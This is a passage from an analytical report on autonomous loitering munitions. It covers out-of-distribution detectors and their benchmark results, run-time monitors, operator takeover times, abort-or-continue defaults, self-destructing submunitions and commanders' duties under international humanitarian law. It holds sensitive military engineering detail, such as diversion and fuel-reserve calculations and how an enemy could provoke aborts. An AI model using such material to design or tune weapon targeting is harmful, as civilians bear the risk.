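Developers usually set the threshold with held-back images from inside the envelope. If they have 1,000 and want 95% to pass, they set it so that the 50 most unusual images fall beyond it. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% for similar images. Detecting conditions outside the envelope is what protects civilians, but the detection rate depends on what those conditions are, and testers can measure it only on the examples they thought of. A reviewer can therefore get good evidence about false alarms but much weaker evidence about detection.

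The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outside image scores higher for unusualness than a randomly chosen inside one, so guessing gives 50%. If three inside images score 1, 2 and 6 and three outside images score 4, 7 and 9, the outside image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%.

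A second common grade, the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), has two opposite meanings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts an OOD image as a positive, so its figure is the share of inside images that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95% of outside ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of outside images that the detector accepts when it also accepts 95% of inside ones. A procurement contract has to specify which meaning applies, because a figure of 30% for the example weapon could mean either that it stops in 30% of cases inside the envelope or that it continues in 30% of cases outside it.

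### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. The results below are AUROCs for a standard network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ASH adjusts the network's internal values before scoring.

| Method | Novelties that are hard to tell apart from known classes | Easier novelties |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
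| Mahalanobis, original version | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method did best on every collection, and ASH did much worse on small images. The low Mahalanobis figures are out of date because later researchers improved the method by first scaling every feature list to the same length. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that this version or a close variant did best for six of the eight trained classifiers they tested. The harder column matters more for a weapon, which is likely to encounter machines that resemble launchers.

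Zhang and colleagues also added altered images of known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counted an alarm on them as a mistake. Most methods lost more than ten points, and MSP fell from 76% to 61%. They regard these alarms as a serious fault, since the object still belongs to a known class. For a weapon the alarms are partly useful, because a launcher in thick fog is outside the tested conditions even though it is still a launcher.

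The newest results show that a detector's measured error rate depends heavily on which unknown images it is tested on. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran one strong classifier against 15 sets of unknown images and picked the best of 21 detectors for each set. The share of unknown images accepted as known was 1.2% for a set of plants, 16.9% for a carefully cleaned benchmark and 65.0% for their own set. Their set consists of 655 images that ImageNet's makers had wrongly filed under a known class, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. No usable combination of model and detector got below 51% on it. Real users would do worse than these figures, because they cannot pick the best detector for each set after seeing how each one performs.

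### Objects, aerial views and radar

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can identify what a whole photograph shows. A loitering munition has to find separate objects in a wide scene, which researchers have studied less.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks an object detector's reports with a second model. When the detector reports a potted plant, for example, the method prompts SAM3, a general image model, to find one, and treats the object as unknown if SAM3 finds none. At a setting that rejected 5.00% of known objects, the method accepted 6.56% of unknown objects as known. The detector's mistakes, such as a wrong class or an object that was not there, accounted for 4.73 of the 5.00 percentage points, so most of those rejections were useful.

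These are good results for everyday objects, but *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the usual object-detection benchmarks because they do not penalise a system for ignoring an unknown object. The example weapon will not attack a snow groomer that its recogniser ignores, but if the recogniser ignores a bus beside a launcher, the weapon could kill the passengers when it attacks the launcher.

The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* found that OOD detection in satellite and other remote-sensing images had received relatively little attention. There is more evidence on military vehicles from radar, because American defence agencies released MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types, in the 1990s. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of the types and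 used MSP to flag the other five, which worked fairly well. When they swapped the two groups, with the same sensor and the same ten vehicles, the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more and the method became unreliable.

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes a similar test with seven known MSTAR vehicle types and three unknown ones. More training images per known type made the detector better at flagging the three unknown types but hardly changed its performance on other kinds of unknown image.

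Shaya's experiments suggest one reason why radar results are hard to rely on. When Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, a network trained on such images still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It was using the ground around the vehicle. On the newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network scored 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on but 22.8% on new ones. Shaya tested recognition rather than OOD detection, but a detector that uses such a network's features probably responds to the background as much as to the vehicle. It could then pass an unknown vehicle against a familiar background and flag a known one against a new background.

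Adding images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognizing the others from that angle. When Shaya gave the network training images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The network misidentified most vehicles of the few missing types as types that had such images.

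### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula will not fix these problems. MSP and energy measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and the Mahalanobis method measures how unusual the features are. Neither measurement establishes whether the image comes from outside the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 larger models, methods based on logits accepted an average of more than 60% of unknown images when set to accept 95% of known ones.

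Another weakness of ensembles is that their members agree more as the training data grows, even about objects that none of them has learned. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. When Li and colleagues filled that class with cups and skyscrapers, the network flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters.

Rozumnyi and colleagues have evidence that the problem is easier to solve for models trained on both images and text. When they gave eight such models the correct names of the unknown objects, the share accepted fell to 13.8% on average. The models' features held enough information to separate the objects, but the models had lacked the names. When the researchers instead used names that a language model had proposed as close relatives of the known classes, the share was 58.6%. This favours including a long list of look-alikes in the approval's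 Annex B, though the list will not help with a machine that isn't on it.

Even a detector that answered the question Li and colleagues want answered would miss some dangerous cases, because a recogniser can make mistakes on familiar input. It may mistake a tractor for a launcher in an ordinary green field, in the same light as thousands of training images. It may also correctly identify a launcher in a kind of drizzle that was absent from its training data. An OOD detector should raise an alarm for the drizzle but not for the tractor, although only mistaking the tractor leads to a false engagement.

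Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss. They simulated the detector on 27 test sets and two networks, using the true labels to reject every image from outside the training distribution and accept every image from inside it. When the outside images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when they were altered or adversarial versions of known images.

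The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on how many images come from outside the envelope, and it can be much larger when few do. Suppose the example weapon has 1,000 encounters, 20 of them outside the envelope. Its recogniser is wrong in all 20 and in 1% of the other 980, which is about ten more errors. A perfect OOD detector catches the 20 errors outside the envelope but misses those inside it, about a third of the total.

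Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on a task that resembles the weapon's, finding a runway in the view from an approaching aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images. A direct monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the declared limits but had no weather data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges. A third monitor compared the runway recogniser's internal values with those it had produced when it was right. The figures are percentages of all images.

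| Monitor | Wrong outputs stopped | Wrong outputs let through | Right outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Declared limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Signs of error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together stopped about half of the errors, but they also discarded 41% of all images. The error rate therefore fell only slightly, from 20.2% without any monitor to 17.7% (10.5 / 59.2) among the images they let through.

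The OOD monitor did better when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. It stopped nearly every error under strong blur or noise, while the third monitor missed most of them. In the heaviest fog, the recogniser was wrong on 29.3% of all images. The OOD monitor stopped nearly all of these (28.1% of all images), but it also stopped correct outputs on another 66.6% of all images. One type of frosted blur raised the error rate to 38.6%, and the monitor stopped errors on only 6.0% of all images. The OOD method was deliberately simple and the recogniser small, so better versions of both would probably improve these figures. Dario and colleagues still judge that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

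The last column should be read differently for weapons. When the direct monitor stops a correct output, the aircraft was outside its declared limits and the recogniser happened to be correct. An airline would count this as a false alarm, but a legal reviewer should count it as the monitor working properly, because the approval covers only the declared conditions. This reasoning does not apply to the OOD monitor, which can reject an image well inside the envelope merely because it is unusually bright.

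### What an alarm is worth

A detector's value also depends on how often the weapon leaves its envelope. Suppose 20 of 1,000 encounters (2%) fall outside the envelope, and the detector catches 90% of those but gives false alarms in 10% of the encounters inside. It would flag 18 of the 20 encounters outside and 98 of the 980 inside, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

With π for the share of encounters outside the envelope, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

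share of alarms that are true = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

More than five in six alarms would be unnecessary, whether an alarm makes the weapon abort or refer the decision to a human. An operator who learns this may start to dismiss them.

Now suppose the enemy has moved the fighting into untested conditions, and 200 of 1,000 encounters fall outside the envelope. The monitor flags only 100 of these 200 because they are unlike the novel conditions in its tests. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, it also flags 80 of the 800 encounters inside the envelope. The weapon proceeds in the remaining 820 encounters, of which 100, or 12%, are outside the envelope.

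| | 2% outside, 90% detection | 20% outside, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 18 | 100 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Encounters allowed to proceed | 884 | 820 |
| Of these, outside the envelope | 2 (0.2%) | 100 (12%) |

In the second case, 56% of the alarms are true, so an operator who judges the monitor by its alarms will trust it more, even though the absence of an alarm is now much weaker evidence that conditions are still inside the envelope. A 50% detection rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption, given the results on the hardest benchmarks.

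These figures are based on one decision per encounter, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 72,000 in a 40-minute search. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per picture, that is 3,600 false alarms. Developers can average the scores over several seconds, which removes brief glitches but not errors with a lasting cause, such as low sun on wet fields, which affects every picture in the same way. Averaging can also hide a single strange object, so the monitor needs one check for individual pictures and another for gradual change across many pictures.

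### Novelties that nobody chose

Developers can improve a detector by training it on examples of what it should reject. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, investigated what detectors learn from these examples. They trained detectors on samples from several collections of unknown images. The usual test used other images from the same collections, while a stricter test used a collection from which no images had been used in training.

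For a simple detector fitted to the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the AUROC was 94.5% in the usual test and 74.7% in the stricter one. A score that Lee and Kang had not fitted to any unknown images reached 80.8% in the stricter test, so fitting to known unknowns had made the detector worse at finding new ones. On ImageNet the fitted detector's AUROC fell less, from 98.9% to 91.7%, and stayed above the unfitted score's 89.1%. Choosing only one setting on a separate validation collection did not inflate results in this way.

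If a developer tunes the example weapon's alarm on tractors and excavators, testing it on more tractors and excavators therefore shows little about whether it will detect other kinds of novelty. Testers should hold back whole kinds, such as snow groomers or flooded fields, and not tell the developer which ones. That would be a much fairer test, though it would still cover only novelties that the testers could imagine and obtain.

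Theory gives a reason to expect this limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee good detection when known and unknown inputs may overlap and the unknowns are unrestricted. Suppose a blurred tracked shape could be either an approved launcher or a civilian machine from outside the envelope. The best decision depends on how many such civilian machines the war will bring. A method cannot learn this from training data that contains only known vehicles, so it will sometimes choose badly.

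A system can learn to detect unknown inputs under certain conditions, but those conditions can be strict. For one setting where known and unknown inputs never overlap, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is learnable only if the method can choose from every possible rule except the one that calls everything unknown. In practice, any promise about detection depends on assumptions about what the unknown inputs look like, and a developer should have to state those assumptions in the test report.

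An enemy can also evade detectors on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues warn that existing methods are easy to compromise.

### What no onboard monitor can measure

If two situations produce the same sensor readings, every score calculated from those readings is the same. Suppose an army gives an old tracked launcher to a fire service, which removes the missiles, leaves the empty tubes in place and uses the vehicle to reach forest fires. Its shape, heat and movement may match the target profile. If the time, position, visibility and link are also within their limits, and the image closely resembles the training data, both kinds of monitor will correctly report nothing unusual, even though the strike would be a false engagement.

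The same is true of the ally's launcher and the family in the barn from the earlier examples. A better camera would help only if the change had a visible sign, such as a new coat of paint, and the developers had trained the recogniser to look for it.

Where the weapon depends on information from headquarters, it can at least check how old that information is. The sample approval sets an age limit for information about civilians but relies on headquarters to calculate the age before launch. The manufacturer could instead have headquarters load an expiry time into the weapon, after which it would not strike. That would catch a launch delayed by half an hour, but not a report that was already wrong when headquarters received it.

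## What the weapon does after leaving the envelope: abort or refer to a human

Unlike a car, a munition in flight cannot stop when its monitor detects that it has left its envelope. It carries explosive and will come down somewhere, so any response can hurt someone.

| Response | What it needs | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Nothing more | The target survives and may shoot; the weapon is still armed and airborne |
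| Loiter | Fuel and fresh information about the area | Civilians may arrive; when the fuel runs out, the weapon falls wherever it is |
| Return | Fuel, navigation and a way to make the warhead safe | A live warhead may land among the army's own troops |
| Divert | Fuel, navigation and an empty place chosen in advance | Someone may be there |
| Disarm | A fuse that can lock in flight | The weapon still hits the ground and leaves explosive behind |
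| Self-destruct | A working detonator and enough height | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Ask an operator | A link, a trained person and time | The answer may come late or be wrong |

Holding fire and loitering only postpone the choice. A disarmed weapon can still be dangerous. If the example weapon weighs 15 kg and flies at 50 m/s (both figures invented), it hits the ground with the energy of a 1,500 kg car at 18 km/h. It also leaves behind a warhead that a farmer may find months later.

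The least bad plan is probably for the weapon to hold fire, fly to an empty field that headquarters chose before launch, and self-destruct above it, with disarming as the back-up. If the field is in the middle of the 10 km square, the farthest corner is 7.1 km away. The flight from that corner takes 141 seconds in still air and 202 seconds against a 15 m/s wind, so the weapon has to keep about three and a half minutes of fuel in reserve.

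The plan also has to work when false satellite signals made the weapon leave its envelope. Inertial navigation that drifts by 10 m a minute could be wrong by about 430 m after a 40-minute search and the diversion. Headquarters would therefore need to find an empty circle with a radius of at least 460 m, which includes 30 m for the effects of the warhead. In enemy territory, the best available site may be a lake.

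### A simple program in charge of a complex one

Something has to trigger the plan to abort or refer to a human even when the recogniser gives a wrong result with high confidence. Aviation engineers use a method for this called run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified program monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which the complex part of the system was a human. A student F-16 pilot blacked out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023)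 credits this system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and notes that it contains no machine learning.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple back-up that they can. A monitor switches to the back-up when the system nears an unsafe state. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this idea into an industry standard. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a draft of the current edition and explain its central rule. Wherever the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the whole system safe. If either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation there.

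Nagarajan and colleagues list area and duration among the suitable limits, and a munition's monitor can check both with little more than a clock and a subtraction. But the monitor has to act before the weapon reaches a limit, because Hobbs and colleagues distinguish being within a limit from being able to stay within it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is already unsafe because it cannot stop in time. If the example weapon's dive lasts eight seconds, the monitor has to forbid any dive that starts later than 39 minutes and 52 seconds into a 40-minute search. The weapon also needs room to turn before it leaves its area. At 50 m/s and a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 255 m, and its position estimate may be off by 250 m, so it has to start turning about 505 m from the edge.

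Recognition is much harder to supervise this way, because the monitor needs a test that is simpler and more trustworthy than the system it checks. No simple test can tell a launcher from a tractor, and a second learned recogniser would be as hard to verify as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the method has progressed for cars. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. It detects obstacles without identifying them, and its only override is a full stop. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting almost anything, but a weapon must identify an object before striking it.

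In the newer design, the safety layer reports the broken limit to the learned layer, which can then propose another action. If that also fails the check, the safety layer takes over. A munition could use this to replan a search path that strays towards the edge of its area. Retrying would be a bad way to handle doubt about a target. If the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a launcher in 5% of looks, five independent looks give it a 23% chance of making the mistake at least once. A refusal to attack an object should therefore hold for the rest of the flight.

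The ASTM standard allows a human to serve as the recovery function, as happens when a weapon refers a decision to an operator. Under the rule that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the operator would have to be available wherever the weapon operates. Jamming can cut off the operator at any moment, so the weapon also needs a response that works without one.

### How long the operator has

The time left for an operator is the distance to the target divided by the weapon's speed, minus the link delay in both directions and the time the weapon needs to break off. A munition 1,500 m from its target reaches it in 30 seconds at 50 m/s, but in only 6 seconds at 250 m/s.

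Most evidence on how quickly people react in such handovers comes from driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in simulators. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The table subtracts that mean and assumes that one second is enough to break off, which is generous for the faster weapon.

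| | 50 m/s | 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 1,500 m | 30 s | 6 s |
| After 1 s to break off | 29 s | 5 s |
| After a 1 s link delay and 2.7 s of reaction | 25.3 s | 1.3 s |
| With a 5 s link delay instead | 21.3 s | −2.7 s |

Liang and colleagues call the time left over after a takeover the "takeover buffer" and regard a negative buffer as hazardous. The buffer is negative for the fast munition with the slow link, because the weapon hits the target before the average person's answer can reach it.

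The example weapon has less time than the slow munition in the table because its camera can recognise vehicles only within 1 km. That gives it 20 seconds, or 11.3 with the slower link. It can avoid most of the problem by referring the decision to a human before it commits to a dive and circling while it waits, though this uses fuel and the weapon may lose sight of the target. A missile flying at 250 m/s usually cannot circle, so referral during its final approach is close to useless.

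Several weapons may also refer decisions to a human at once, because they enter the same snow shower. If one operator supervises four of them and needs ten seconds for each decision, the fourth waits 30 seconds before the operator looks at its picture.

### How well people take over

The 2.7-second figure is a poor basis for planning. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that averages hide people who took much longer, and that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over but not how well. Drivers were slower when they held a device or were looking at something else, and faster when the request came as a sound or vibration. According to earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds is adequate. The fast munition allows less than 7 seconds, even before subtracting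 any delay.

People given more time to respond generally take longer and perform better, up to a point. The 19.79-second average came from a study with a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast those drivers could have reacted. Requests can also come too early, since drivers may take them for false alarms.

Taking the wheel is also easier than identifying a target. A driver sees the road directly, but a munition's operator sees video from the same camera that has just left its tested conditions. Fog that causes a referral, for example, also obscures the operator's view.

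Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested a task closer to the operator's job. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the cadets then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets were right 77% of the time. A comparison group of young people from nine countries, all with some university education, was right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

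The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested "under these conditions" (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary use. But once the weapon has left its envelope, that trust could be misplaced, because an operator who knows that the example weapon passed 14,400 clean runs may defer to it in conditions that none of those runs covered. The screen should therefore state why the weapon referred the decision, for example "snow cover: not tested", before it shows the recogniser's label.

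The experiment used students and still pictures, and the cadets always formed their own opinion first. An operator who sees the weapon's label first would probably defer to it more often.

Referral to a human also raises a legal problem, because the sample approval forbids any use of the weapon outside its listed conditions. An operator could therefore approve a strike only if the alarm was false and conditions were still inside the envelope. If the army wants operators to authorise strikes outside the envelope, the reviewers have to approve that as a separate mode and test the operators as well as the recogniser.

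### Choosing the default before launch

When the link fails, nobody can tell the weapon what to do about the failure. The commander has to settle the response beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for this kind of problem, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The people responsible would work through simulations and exercises at a human pace and then authorise the weapon's later actions in writing. Devitt offers a method and leaves the actual limits to others. For the example weapon, they might look like this:

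| Reason for the exit | Response with a link | Response without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Measured visibility below 2.5 km | Hold fire until it has stayed above 2.5 km for a minute | The same |
| Unfamiliar object | Refuse it and ask the operator | Refuse it and search elsewhere |
| Possible position error reaches 250 m | Stop searching, divert and self-destruct | The same |
| 40 minutes have passed | Divert and self-destruct | The same |
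| Headquarters cancels the attack | Divert and self-destruct | Do the same when the last permission expires |

The case in the last row requires a permission that expires. Suppose headquarters renews it every two minutes, and the weapon may strike only if the latest renewal is less than ten minutes old. A short loss of contact then does not end the mission, and if headquarters cancels the mission but the message never arrives, the permission still expires within ten minutes. Ten minutes is a long time if a column of refugees has just entered the area, so the commander would have to set a shorter limit where such movements are likely.

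### Abort if unsure, or continue unless countermanded

US Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon either end the engagement or ask a human for input, while the HALO Act would require it to stop. Neither fully specifies what happens if the human doesn't reply. An unanswered request leads to a strike under a "continue unless countermanded" rule but not under "abort if unsure".

Suppose the recogniser has classified 100 objects as targets, the monitor has flagged all of them, and jamming prevents an answer for 50. If 16% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example, "continue" leads to 50 strikes, eight of them outside the envelope. "Abort" prevents those eight, but also the 42 that the army's approval would have allowed.

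Officers have good reasons to dislike that loss. An air-defence vehicle that survives may shoot down a crewed aircraft an hour later. An enemy who learns what triggers an abort can provoke one cheaply with a jammer or unusual paint. Commanders who expect their autonomous weapons to abort may use artillery instead, which could do more harm to the surrounding area.

Sending more weapons can partly make up for aborts. If each weapon has a 30% chance of aborting and the aborts are independent, at least one of four will continue 99% of the time. But one jammer can make all four abort, so extra weapons help more with chance aborts than with those an enemy causes. Rejecting a single object is also a smaller loss than ending the mission, because the weapon can look for another target.

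The better argument for aborting is that jamming is more dangerous if the weapon continues, because the enemy can then cut off the supervisor while the weapon remains free to strike. The evidence behind the approval also does not cover the eight strikes outside the envelope, and an army cannot fairly count attacks it had no permission to make as lost opportunities.

Continuing the attack by default is easier to defend for a warship's close-in gun facing a missile over a stretch of sea known to be empty. The missile could kill the crew if the gun held fire, and the gun's users can read its target profile. Neither reason applies to the example weapon, which attacks over farmland, so it should abort by default.

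### Munitions that already destroy themselves

Some fielded weapons already have a fixed response to finding no target. The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters, each with four disc-shaped warheads called Skeets, which use infrared and laser sensors to detect vehicles. The arms researcher Jenzen-Jones describes three safety modes. A Skeet that finds no target destroys itself eight seconds after release or about 15 m above the ground. If both mechanisms fail, a battery time-out is meant to make it inert within minutes of landing. The time-out is a good back-up because it works by losing power.

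Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW* calls the weapon the only standard US Air Force cluster munition to meet a former requirement for a failure rate below 1%. However, Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least three attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen that left canisters on the ground with Skeets still attached. After one attack near a cement factory in Amran, workers photographed three such canisters, one holding four Skeets and two holding two each, as well as a loose unexploded Skeet.

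The failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many bombs fell there. If there was only one, the nine duds would be 22.5% of its 40 Skeets. The eight attached Skeets are also closer to three canister failures than to eight independent ones. Still, the finding shows a gap in the American export rule, which limited unexploded ordnance "after arming" to 1%. Jenzen-Jones explains that a Skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and released it. Skeets that never left the canister could therefore be excluded from the 1% limit, even though they left explosive in a quarry. A contract for the example weapon should count every munition launched, whether or not it armed.

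Self-destruction can also injure people, because the Skeet is built to fire metal downwards from the air. Human Rights Watch reports that CBU-105s injured a woman and two children in their homes in the port of Hodaida in December 2015, though its account does not establish whether those warheads had detected a target or timed out.

General Dynamics advertises the SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, as having two redundant self-destruct mechanisms and complying with American rules on unexploded ordnance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reports that experts believe self-destruct features reduce but do not eliminate the problem of unexploded submunitions.

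Britain's Brimstone, a radar-guided anti-armour missile, comes closer to an operating envelope because its users set the boundaries for each mission. In one mode, according to CSIS, it searches a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles. A briefing published by the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the distances at which it starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. Army Technology adds that the missile can ignore everything before a given point, which protects whatever lies between the aircraft and the box. The missile is still current, as Think Defence reports that the British defence ministry announced clearances in October 2026 for its use on the Protector drone. These descriptions include no dud rate, but they show that armies accept automatic limits on place, which are the kind that run-time assurance handles best.

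### Who has to call off the attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended only once a problem with the attack "becomes apparent", and it does not specify who must act. In the ICRC's view, the duty belongs to the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and they cannot hand it to a machine. A self-deactivation mechanism can help them but does not fulfil the duty by itself.

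If an operator sees a family walk up to the launcher and the link works, the operator has to stop the weapon. If headquarters learns of the family from a drone, whoever there can send the cancellation must do so. The clause is harder to apply when nobody is watching the weapon, because then nothing becomes apparent to anyone. Read literally, it would let commanders reduce their duty to cancel an attack by arranging to know less about it.

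An army could reply that the law requires only what is feasible, and that a gunner cannot recall a shell either. But a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two, while the example weapon searches for 40 minutes, during which a good deal can change. The ICRC also looks at what would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a commander could have used one that let a human intervene before the strike, the duty of precautions may have required it.

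So a commander who launches an unwatched weapon has to fulfil much of the Article 57(2)(b) duty to cancel or suspend an attack beforehand, by setting defaults that make the weapon abort on the signs that would have led a human to cancel. For weapons that allow no intervention, the ICRC calls for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up that deactivates them. Those measures limit the danger from a weapon that has failed to find a target, but they do not protect a family beside a launcher that it has found. A commander who chose an unsupervised munition to save operators when a supervised one was available would have a weak claim that cancelling the attack was not feasible.

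## What the commander must check before and during use

A commander who launches the example weapon over snow violates the terms of the army's approval, but does not necessarily break international law. No treaty mentions operating envelopes, so any legal duty to stay within them has to come from the general rules on attacks.

### Deriving a duty to stay inside the envelope

The argument has four steps:

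1. Commanders must take feasible precautions, and they cannot do so without some estimate of what the weapon will hit.
2. For a learned recogniser, that estimate has to come from tests in similar conditions.
3. Outside the envelope, nobody has run such tests.
4. A commander who launches there therefore breaches the duty of precautions, unless other evidence supplies the estimate.

The word "feasible" qualifies only some of a commander's duties. The ICRC takes it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, counting military as well as humanitarian considerations, which would not include testing a weapon over snow on the morning of an attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, but Article 57 obliges them without qualification to refrain from an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51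 is also unqualified. A commander can nearly always decide not to launch, though the consequences may be serious.

Relying on tests is easier to defend for recognisers than for older weapons. An artillery officer can use physics to extrapolate to winds stronger than the firing tables cover, but nobody can extrapolate a recogniser's performance to a thaw that its tests didn't cover.

The weakest of the four steps is the claim that nobody has relevant tests outside the envelope, which is too strong near the boundary. If the weapon made no mistakes at 2 km visibility, that is some reason to trust it at 1.9 km. The legal argument is therefore weak just past the boundary but strong in different kinds of conditions, such as snow. The approval still needs a sharp limit, because officers under pressure would otherwise argue over every 100 m. A launch at 1.9 km would violate the approval but may well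 be lawful.

Other evidence can sometimes fill the gap. Suppose a unit flies unarmed copies of the weapon past tractors in the same snowy valley and gets 30 runs without an error. By the formula used for the test programme, the error rate could still be almost 10% per run, and with two tractors in the search area the chance of a false engagement could be 18%. This would give the commander only a poor estimate. Evidence about the ground may be better. If a surveillance drone shows that a small area contains no people and nothing the recogniser could mistake for a launcher, the recogniser's error rate hardly matters. The law requires a sound basis for expecting limited harm, and testing the weapon is one way to get it. Either kind of evidence should go to the reviewers, who can widen the approval.

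The decision is harder when the need is urgent, as when snow covers the search area, an air-defence vehicle threatens a transport aircraft with 60 soldiers aboard, and the example weapon is the only one in range. Saving 60 soldiers is a large military advantage, so the proportionality rule tolerates more expected civilian harm, but the commander still lacks the estimate needed to apply the rule. If the weapon is about as likely to dive on a tractor as on a launcher, the commander cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and Article 51 prohibits the attack regardless of the military advantage.

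The lack of an alternative weapon has a similarly limited effect. If the commander has only one weapon, the duty to choose the least harmful means has no practical effect, but the other rules still apply. The commander has a stronger case for using the weapon when there is an alternative that is worse. If the only other option is to fire 40 shells at the edge of a village, a single small warhead may do less damage even under the worst assumption about how well its recogniser works. This comparison matters only if both attacks are otherwise lawful.

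The argument therefore supports a strong presumption against launching the weapon outside its envelope. A commander can rebut that presumption with evidence about the weapon or the place, but urgency alone is not enough.

### Every possible strike, or a reasonable decision

The ICRC reaches a stricter conclusion through different reasoning. Even if a weapon has passed its legal review, using it can be unlawful, because a commander who cannot understand, predict and explain its effects in the circumstances makes an indiscriminate attack. The commander must know how darkness and weather affect the sensors. The information must be current, and staff must keep collecting it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.

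Read literally, the ICRC's rule that every possible strike in the whole area and period must be lawful would prohibit almost any weapon that uses machine learning to recognise targets. A strike on a tractor in ordinary civilian use is never lawful, and no finite number of tests can show that such a strike is impossible. Elsewhere, the ICRC's wording is less strict, referring to "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to a user who is "reasonably satisfied".

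A more workable reading is that the commander must consider every place where the weapon might strike, rather than rely on the average density of civilians across the area. In the earlier example, where all 200 civilians live in one village, the commander would have to exclude the village, even though the average density could allow approval of the whole square.

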